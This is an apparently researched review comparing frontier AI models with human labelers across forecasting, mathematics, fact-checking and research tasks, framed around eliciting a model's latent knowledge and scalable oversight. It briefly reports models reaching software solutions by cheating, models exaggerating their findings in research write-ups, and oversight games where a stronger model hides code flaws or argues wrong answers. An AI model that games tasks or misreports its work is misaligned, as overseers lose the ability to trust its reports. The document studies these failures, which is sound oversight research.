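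The model's confidence was more useful for checking facts. Jain and colleagues used the raters' majority vote for the 280 sentences the model was least sure about and the model's verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the model's search results and quotations. Although the raters were less accurate than the model overall, they could correct it on the sentences where it was least sure.

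Model judges more systematically miss what an answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the kind of notes AI systems write after listening to a medical consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, then tested whether eight designs of model judge scored the flawed version lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

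An omission, unlike a false statement, leaves the judge no text to check. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. They cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so this difficulty with omissions seems specific to models. Physicians are not reliable note-takers, though, since all 98 clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited differed from the transcript in at least one important way.

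People may also apply a different standard from the model's. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages to patients, while two versions of a model judge found errors in 43 and 36. The physicians reported more problems with clinical reasoning and far fewer with communication than the judges did. They must have disagreed with the first judge on at least 14 messages, and with the second on at least 21, about whether there was any error. No third source settled who was right, so these messages count as discriminating questions but can't be assigned to b or c.

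Valjakka and colleagues compared human labels with those of graders including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A grader's capability alone did not determine how strongly it tended to mark true additions as errors.

Specialists can catch errors that remain after a model has checked every claim. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims about heart treatment that a model had accepted as correct, and rejected 5. All five departed subtly from the guidelines. Two of them gave the threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Adjusted for how the claims were selected, the estimated error rate among all accepted claims was 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

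Of the 100 claims, the expert rejected 3 of the 11 that a second model had disputed, but only 2 of the 89 drawn at random. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a specialist with limited time should start with the claims that two models disagree on.

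## Tasks at which models already beat people

Raters would avoid many of their mistakes if they had more time or expertise. But on a few tasks, even careful, motivated people do worse than a model. The correct answers for these tasks can come from the rest of a text, the author of a blog post or a later event.

A task at which models beat people is a good test of a reporter only if the model can state what it knows when asked a plain question, and if a human simulator would be wrong often enough for an experimenter to notice. It also matters whether people could learn the task, because training the labelers would then shrink the gap between them and the model.

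### Predicting the next word

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) compared people with models at the task models are pretrained on. In the first of two experiments, 60 people worked through random web pages one token at a time, typing the token they thought most likely to come next and then seeing the right one. The participants came from an AI safety lab and a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour.

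The human participants were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant.

Part of this gap may come from the format, because tokens often split words in unfamiliar places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words (62% of the total), the gap narrowed considerably. But that filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from split words.

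The second experiment measured *perplexity*, which depends on the probability a predictor gives to the right token. A perplexity of 12 means the predictor is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers asked people to compare two tokens at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and "dog" was the right one. If someone thinks "cat" is half as likely as "dog" and "rug" a quarter as likely, they must give "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers used GPT-2 small to pick plausible alternatives and corrected for that choice in the calculation.

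After 1,640 comparisons by 54 people, the estimated human perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small. This result is less convincing than the first because participants could choose only from 11 percentages, some found the scoring confusing, and the calculation assumes that everyone has the same expectations. Some of the high perplexity therefore reflects difficulty expressing probabilities rather than poor knowledge of language.

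#### Would training help?

Go programs are considered superhuman because they beat professionals who have practised for years, but nobody has practised next-token prediction that much. The seven participants who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, no better than the rest. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could beat small models with enough practice, but even the best would very probably lose to substantially larger ones. They did not measure this, though models have grown a great deal since GPT-3.

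Oh and Linzen argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) that models' predictions have also moved away from those of ordinary readers. People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times are indirect evidence of what they find predictable. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but this relationship has reversed in studies since about 2022, which used more powerful models.

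Oh and Linzen suggest two reasons. One is that models have read far more than people and remember far more of what they read. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. A model can therefore predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many readers can't.

The other reason is that a model can retrieve any earlier word in the text it is processing. A reader may forget a minor character in a long Russian novel, but a model can easily predict that the name will return. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for both explanations preliminary, because few experiments have varied readers' memory or knowledge directly.

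A labeler with a search engine and time to reread could make up for some of this. The reversal also suggests that better text prediction isn't enough to make a model a good human simulator. The model must also learn which things the labeler has forgotten or never knew.

A model that simulated the participants in Shlegeris and colleagues' study would be noticeably worse than GPT-3 at predicting the next token. If GPT-3's mistakes were unrelated to the participants', an experimenter would have an 80% chance of detecting its lead after about 55 tokens. But developers rarely need to ask a model for the next token. They would rather ask about the knowledge behind the prediction, such as who wrote the text.

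### Guessing who wrote a text

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed people and models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post the man was more likely to have written. The answer key came from the bloggers' own reports of their sex. The researchers chose the task to study abilities that models already have, not to improve them.

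Five native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience labeled 48 pairs for training and 100 for testing. They were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. Since 100 pairs is a small sample, their true accuracy could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, still well below the models' scores.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Five people | 60% |
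| Llama model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% |
| Llama model trained on its own labels | 79.7% |
| Llama model trained on correct labels | 80.5% |

When the researchers also put the people's labels into a model's prompt as examples, the model performed below its full ability.

The reason isn't clear. Almost half the examples were wrong, so the model may have failed to infer the rule they followed. Or it may have learned a pattern in the people's mistakes and reproduced it, as a human simulator would. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model and the people chose the same wrong answers on the test pairs.

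#### Training without labels

The model that labeled its own training data used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. For example, if a model can distinguish men's blogs from women's fairly well, a few correctly labeled pairs should make the other correct labels more probable, while random labels would be harder to predict from one another.

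This measure, *mutual predictability*, is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing the others. By itself, it would reward a useless solution in which every label is "true", since that is also easy to predict. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions. "A is more likely to be by a man than B" and "B is more likely to be by a man than A" can't both be true. The full score is

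score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts and usually starts at 50.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. It favors unlabeled examples that have a logical connection to labeled ones.
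3. The model reads the other labeled examples and chooses the label it considers most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the method tries each consistent combination of the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, which helps it escape from a poor starting point.
6. It repeats these steps until it has labeled the dataset, then uses the labels to train the model.

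Over time, the method becomes less likely to accept a lower score. With the published settings, it would accept a drop of 2 points 82% of the time on the first step and about 21% of the time on the thousandth.

The method also did well on tasks where people are better judges. On TruthfulQA, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for training on correct labels. On a test of which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, while training on crowd workers' labels gave 65.5%.

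However, the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model could not have known about this preference. What a typical labeler would say might also be a prominent concept, so high mutual predictability doesn't guarantee true labels. Researchers have since found other settings where label-free methods fail.

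On the blog posts, though, the result rules out that the model was just simulating the five people, since a simulator would have scored about 60%. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, only the model is right on about 32% of the pairs and only the people are right on about 12%, so a test would need only about 85 pairs to detect the difference. People might score above 60% if they practised with the correct answers, because they could learn some of the clues the model uses.

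### Forecasting events

When an experimenter asks who will win next year's election, neither the model nor the labeler can look up the answer. They can only give probabilities, which the experimenter checks against the result after the election. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

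Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that the best model they tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, the same as someone who always gives about 68% to the outcome that occurs. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, still scored modestly better.

By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

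The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but more recent contests partly support its caution.

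Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in a separate contest that ended in September 2026.

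Some of the models' accuracy may come from copying prediction-market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, tested the forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none reliably beat the price they had received. A forecast that only repeats the market price contains no information that a labeler couldn't look up.

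#### Ordinary labelers

The best people and the best AI systems are therefore about equally good at forecasting, but most labelers aren't superforecasters. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. An AI system that matches superforecasters is probably much better at forecasting than ordinary labelers.

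Direct comparisons between models and people are harder to find. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) describes a project that scored football predictions against betting odds. Partway through the tournament, AI agents averaged −158 points and people averaged −725. The difference was smaller for people who had predicted more than half of the matches.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) cites decades of research showing that people can learn to forecast better. But models are also faster. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A labeler with a translator and enough time could have done the same, so this part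 of the gap depends on the deadline.

#### How a simulator would fail

Suppose a model correctly gives each of many events an 80% chance, while labelers give each 60%. A translator, which reports the model's beliefs, and a simulator, which reports what the labelers would believe, would both answer "yes" each time. But the translator's probabilities would have an average Brier score of 0.16 and the simulator's 0.20, where lower is better.

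If the events are unrelated, an experimenter needs about 125 of them for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the labelers say 75%, the experimenter needs about 2,000. A simulator of an ordinary labeler might therefore be detected within a few months of short-term questions, while a simulator of a superforecaster could go undetected for years.

Questions about what would happen under some condition are harder to test, because nobody observes the outcome if the condition isn't met. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters.

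### Predicting experiments

Predictions about experiments can be checked sooner than predictions about world events. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared specialists with a purpose-built AI system at predicting which of two ideas about language models would work better. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs of ideas, spending an average of nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the AI system was right on 64.4%.

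That lead amounts to only seven pairs. If the specialists' and the system's mistakes were unrelated, McNemar's test statistic would be about 1.5, too low to rule out luck. Even a group of the most accurate specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, scored 60%. The task is clearly hard for people, but the study is weaker evidence that the system is better at it.

Results in other fields are mixed. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that models distinguished real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones with 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. On the natural-science experiments in *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better.

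The experts in *SciPredict* knew which results they could predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. The models could not tell which results they could predict. A developer could use the experts' ratings to collect labels only where experts are confident, which would remove many of the mistakes that favor a simulator. On the questions left out, the model and the experts are both usually wrong, so the model has little knowledge to elicit.

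More recent models can predict the results of some experiments quite well. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and measured their effects. Models had to predict each new score before seeing the results. Averaging one program's predictions with those of a second model, for example, reduced its error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

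The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. It underestimated large effects, and its accuracy varied greatly by task. Its predictions accounted for 94% of the variation on a test of detecting toxic comments but only 39% on one of identifying dog breeds.

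*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models' forecasts on the plans that economists register before an experiment, using results that came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or predicting the average effect in other papers. Neither this comparison nor Bansal and colleagues' comparison of models with one another includes the human scores needed to calculate a knowledge gap.

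Experimenters could fill that gap in the evidence with little effort. Labelers can predict whether a change will improve the score, and a computer can then produce the answer. Bansal and colleagues found that many changes had effects so small that whether they helped or hurt the score might depend on how the data was divided. Leaving out those changes would make it easier to see whether a reporter's predictions follow the model or the labelers.

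### Chess concepts without a name

In all these tasks, people understand the question even when they can't answer it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing itself rather than from human games, so it could develop ideas that people had no words for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

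Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Chess grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated each pattern, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kind.

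All four players improved. There were so few of them, and no comparison group, that ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests experts can learn at least part of what the program knows.

The question "What is the best move here?" has a clear answer, and a simulator of a grandmaster would visibly fail on positions that grandmasters misjudge. An answer to "Why is it the best move?" is much harder to test. A simulator could give a conventional explanation that a grandmaster would accept, while a direct translator would have to express an idea the grandmaster has no concept for. The researchers conveyed these ideas through examples, which could eventually help a labeler understand enough to judge an explanation.

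## Where the gap has opened by late 2026

By late 2026, the best models beat an ordinary labeler on most subjects where anyone has compared the two. Whether they also beat a specialist with time and tools, or the best people alive, depends much more on the subject. The table gives rough estimates of where the leading models stand.

| Subject | Ordinary labeler | Specialist with time and tools | Best people alive |
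|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Ahead, 98% to 82% | About level | About level |
| Science exam questions (GPQA) | Ahead since GPT-4 | Ahead, 96% to about 70% | Not measured |
| Written health advice | Ahead | Ahead since about April 2025, on OpenAI's tests | Not measured |
| Forecasting | Probably ahead | About level since mid-2026 | About level since mid-2026 |
| Finding mathematical proofs | Ahead since about 2023 | Ahead since 2025 or 2026 | Ahead on many open problems since autumn 2026 |
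| Programming | Ahead | Ahead in contests since early 2025, mixed in real work | Not measured |
| Executive decisions | Not measured | Behind, 57% to 92% | Behind |
| Inventing training methods | Not measured | Ahead if a benchmark decides, otherwise behind | Behind |

These estimates mostly concern finding answers. The gap in judging answers can be much smaller, and mathematics shows this best.

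### Mathematics

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives scores for OpenAI's models over several years. In 2021, one model scored 55% on grade-school problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. By 2023, the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam on which many labelers would score lower. On hard problems from high-school competitions, OpenAI's models went from 23% in mid-2023 to 95% at the end of 2024. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025.

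FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, is closer to a professional mathematician's work. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Somebody already knew the answers to these problems, so even a perfect score would not put a model ahead of the best people.

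In 2026, models began to solve famous open problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic used its Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

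OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts in October. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that a single internal model wrote them after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The average solution took three hours' worth of computation. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so the model solved roughly 9% of the problems if one counts groups, or 18% if one counts manuscripts. The remaining problems belong in cell d of the four-way table, because neither the model nor anyone else solved them.

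#### Two problems that everyone thought were hard

*3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook algorithms take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced faster algorithms for both problems, but none fast enough to lower the exponent. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower it, and argued from that assumption that dozens of other problems were hard too.

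Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it. Any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption, even if it saves little in practice. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the step count by less than 2%, before allowing for the extra work in each step.

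The method combines older ideas:

1. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about a network with two large groups of points and a small group between them. For certain pairs of points, one from each large group, does any point in the middle connect to both?
2. Multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers (matrices) answers this question. Each entry in the product counts the shared connections of one pair.
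3. Only a small share of the entries matter. Calculating those one at a time is too slow, and so is calculating the whole product.
4. Claude's algorithm starts from a 1982 method for the whole product and leaves out the operations that affect only unwanted entries.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the fourth step with other multiplication methods and failed. Researchers had published the conversions in the first step as evidence that the network question was hard. Once Claude had a fast way to answer that question, the same conversions gave fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

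Suppose an experimenter had asked, just after Claude found the algorithm and before anyone else saw it, whether anyone could lower the exponent for 3SUM. A direct translator would have said yes, while a simulator of almost any specialist would have said no. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a blog draft from about two years earlier that calls both hardness assumptions widely believed. The draft's author believed them too.

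#### Why the gap in judging is smaller

That question stopped separating what the model knew from what specialists knew once they saw the algorithm, because they could check it even though they had not been able to find it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so even labelers who can't follow the argument can tell that it is correct.

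Machine checks seem to matter in practice. OpenAI later withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, and thezvi reports that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. Three errors are too few to estimate the error rate for the rest of that group, but a labeler relying on a persuasive text could miss mistakes of this kind.

A counterexample can be even easier to confirm. The Jacobian conjecture stated that every function of a certain type has an inverse. Fable's counterexample is a formula that a mathematician can check by direct calculation. In mathematics, the gap between models and their labelers is therefore very large in finding results but often small in checking them.

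### Confirming a result and understanding it

A labeler who accepts a theorem because a computer has checked it may still not be able to answer other questions about it. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted by The Week, said that the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are very many polynomials to search.

The *exponential time hypothesis* shows the difference on a larger scale. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that a set of short conditions all hold. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

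An internal Claude model discovered the result, and Anthropic had it formalised in Lean, but the page hosting the paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". An OpenAI model found a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report. When the companies announced their proofs, no one had analysed all of the material.

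Anyone who trusts Lean can tell whether the hypothesis is false. Lean doesn't settle the much harder questions of which idea makes the algorithm work and which of the more than 800 papers that relied on the hypothesis are still useful.

In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, says that researchers who solve a problem also share the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. He expects AI to do most of the solving and people to verify and explain, at least until models improve again. Ryan Williams, another leading specialist, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, so before October a simulator of Williams would have answered differently from a simulator of most of his colleagues.

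People can close the gap in understanding after a result appears. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had published a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. They used a similar approach to find whether k numbers add up to zero, for every odd k, faster than researchers had thought possible. An experimenter could have asked models and specialists in October whether such an extension existed, then graded their answers against the November paper.

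### Where specialists still lead

Software can't check a proposal to reorganise a company the way it can check a mathematical proof. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 European business specialists write 413 questions based on cases from their own work. For each question, the authors listed 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. An answer about dismissing staff in Germany, for instance, might need to include a step involving the works council, which represents employees.

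Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer "solved" a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for qualities such as reasoning and local knowledge. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most questions, 56.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%. Specialists also answered 33 of the questions, and 92.4% of their answers passed.

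The design favors the specialists in two ways. Each of the 33 human answers came from the person who wrote the question and its checklist, so the specialists' 95% score on their own criteria is unsurprising. The question writers also had to rewrite their questions, about 30 times on average, until a smaller Claude model met no more than 60% of the checklist, which is also the pass mark.

The blind rankings are stronger evidence. Graders ranked the human answer first 74% of the time out of seven answers, compared with 14% expected by chance. Still, graders agreed only moderately on the rankings, and the models had no search tools or company files.

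EuroExec also can't show that a model knows more than the specialists, because its answer key consists of their judgments. If a model gave better advice than the specialists would, they might mark it down.

#### Research with and without a clear score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's objectively scored test of whether models can invent training methods. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors (GPUs), without internet access, to find a training technique that matched one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

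Fable 5 produced no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much its technique slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made random variation more likely to look like progress, and both exaggerated their findings in their write-ups. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, also fell short of its results.

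In these results, the models trail a successful research team but not necessarily an ordinary researcher, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had already succeeded. Most specialists might also fail to invent a comparable method with the same resources.

Models can do better than experienced researchers when a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in another model. The agents proposed and tried training methods, and kept improving their scores. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

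Agents did poorly on two open-ended projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and they rarely reconsidered a plan that was going badly. The reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' logs support much of the criticism.

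Cost matters too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI abilities, estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. With some models, AI agents were not better value than people at any budget. With the others, agents were better value only below a certain budget, which was about $3,300 at most.

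Teams with more resources do better still. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best agent scored 23.2% at turning a raw model into an assistant, while teams at the models' own labs scored 51.1%. Months earlier, in September 2025, one of the agents had scored 9.9%.

Programming falls between mathematics and open-ended research. METR (2026) estimated in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The plausible range was 5 to 40 hours, and the estimate would have exceeded 270 hours if METR had counted solutions the model reached by cheating.

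At work, success rates are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Why the gap is uneven

Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical or programming problems if a computer can check the answers. Mint and *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias) both give this as a likely reason for the rapid gains in those subjects. Executive decisions can't be checked this way, because their consequences may take years to appear and depend on many other events. Specialists can grade the answers instead, but they need about five hours to grade six models' answers to one EuroExec question.

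This also affects measurements, because test designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, which are the same tasks that developers can most easily train on. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks therefore overstate what models can do in messier work, and cites OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. That data is also biased, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as the agents improve.

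Models have also read far more than any person, which helps most when the answer depends on facts from several specialties. This breadth of reading explains much of their lead on science questions and some of their lead in mathematics, where an old method from one area may solve a problem in another. Reading helps less with what specialists learned from experience and never wrote down, which is the kind of knowledge EuroExec draws on.

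Cotra's two readers disagreed about whether a model that knows more medicine than most people would also know more about almost everything else. The first reader, who thought it would, was largely right about factual knowledge. On harder work, evidence from 2026 fits the second reader's expectation that abilities would be uneven, so the knowledge gap depends heavily on the questions as well as the labelers.

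Labelers can often close the gap by using what the model learned from. They can run the same kind of automatic check that taught a model to write proofs, or look up a fact that a model learned by reading. The gaps most likely to remain are in judgments that a model makes well but can't easily justify, such as guessing who wrote a text or predicting how an experiment will turn out.

### Released and internal models

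Many of the most striking results in mathematics come from models that the public can't use. Anthropic's internal models found the algorithms for 3SUM and 3-SAT, and an internal OpenAI model wrote the October manuscripts. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Impagliazzo, told The Standard that publishing a proof does not give other researchers equal access to the tool that produced it. Those researchers also can't test whether the model's other answers are truthful.

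Released models are not always far behind. Fable found the Jacobian counterexample, and thezvi quotes someone whose agents had already solved some of OpenAI's October problems using released models.

Two released models could also have reached the 3SUM result with a hint. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 received the 1982 multiplication paper and notes on an approach that researchers had tried and put aside by 2023. Each refuted a closely related conjecture in under half an hour. Without the notes, both failed in all three attempts. When further prompts led them to faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, they doubted their conclusion because it seemed too surprising.

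This complicates the idea of a model that knows more than its labelers. The released models could derive the truth but had also absorbed the specialists' false belief. If an experimenter had simply asked them whether a faster algorithm existed, even a direct translator might have said no.

Developers can use labelers' judgments to train a model long before they release it, so the gap during training can be larger than the one outside researchers measure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Yet the researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed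 some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex.

### Predicting when oversight will fail

Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tried to calculate how oversight gets worse as a model becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a contest between the two and used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare skill. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

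The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games. In one, the stronger side tried to hide a flaw in a program, and in another, it argued for a wrong answer. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher. In this estimate, they allowed for a chain of oversight, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one.

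| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates assume that a single general rating predicts how well a model plays each side of a game. They also assume that skill rises linearly with that rating, except at the lowest and highest levels, where it stays flat, and that the trend holds for systems stronger than those tested. The overseers were models, so the percentages may not apply to people.

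Current models are better at some tasks than others, which makes using a single rating especially doubtful. A labeler with a proof checker can supervise some of the work of a model that is better at mathematics than anyone alive. The same labeler may be unable to judge the model's advice about a redundancy plan, even if a specialist would have given better advice.

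## What experiments on current models can show

Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether experiments on existing models can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Much of the argument depends on how much models know that people don't, which hardly anyone had measured when it began.

### Were the models too weak?

Christiano and colleagues preferred theory to experiments because they thought the models of 2021 were too weak for some of the problems they cared about. They also worried that people might urgently need a solution soon after experiments became straightforward. And they could reject many training methods on paper in the time it takes to build and test one.

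The claim about weak models was reasonable in most subjects. In 2021, OpenAI's model did slightly worse than children at grade-school mathematics, so it would have solved few problems that adult labelers got wrong. Text prediction was an exception, because GPT-3 was already better at it than people. The claim no longer holds if the labelers are generalists. On 28% of Xu and colleagues' questions, even GPT-5-mini, a small model, was right and the majority vote of raters was wrong.

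The history of GPQA gives a rough idea of how much time experimenters have. Specialists scored well above GPT-4 when the test appeared in late 2023, but the leading model now scores well above them. Cotra's experiment needs specialists who know more than the model, so it was possible on these questions for less than three years. The measured gaps don't show when a solution becomes urgent, because that depends on how much people rely on answers they can't check.

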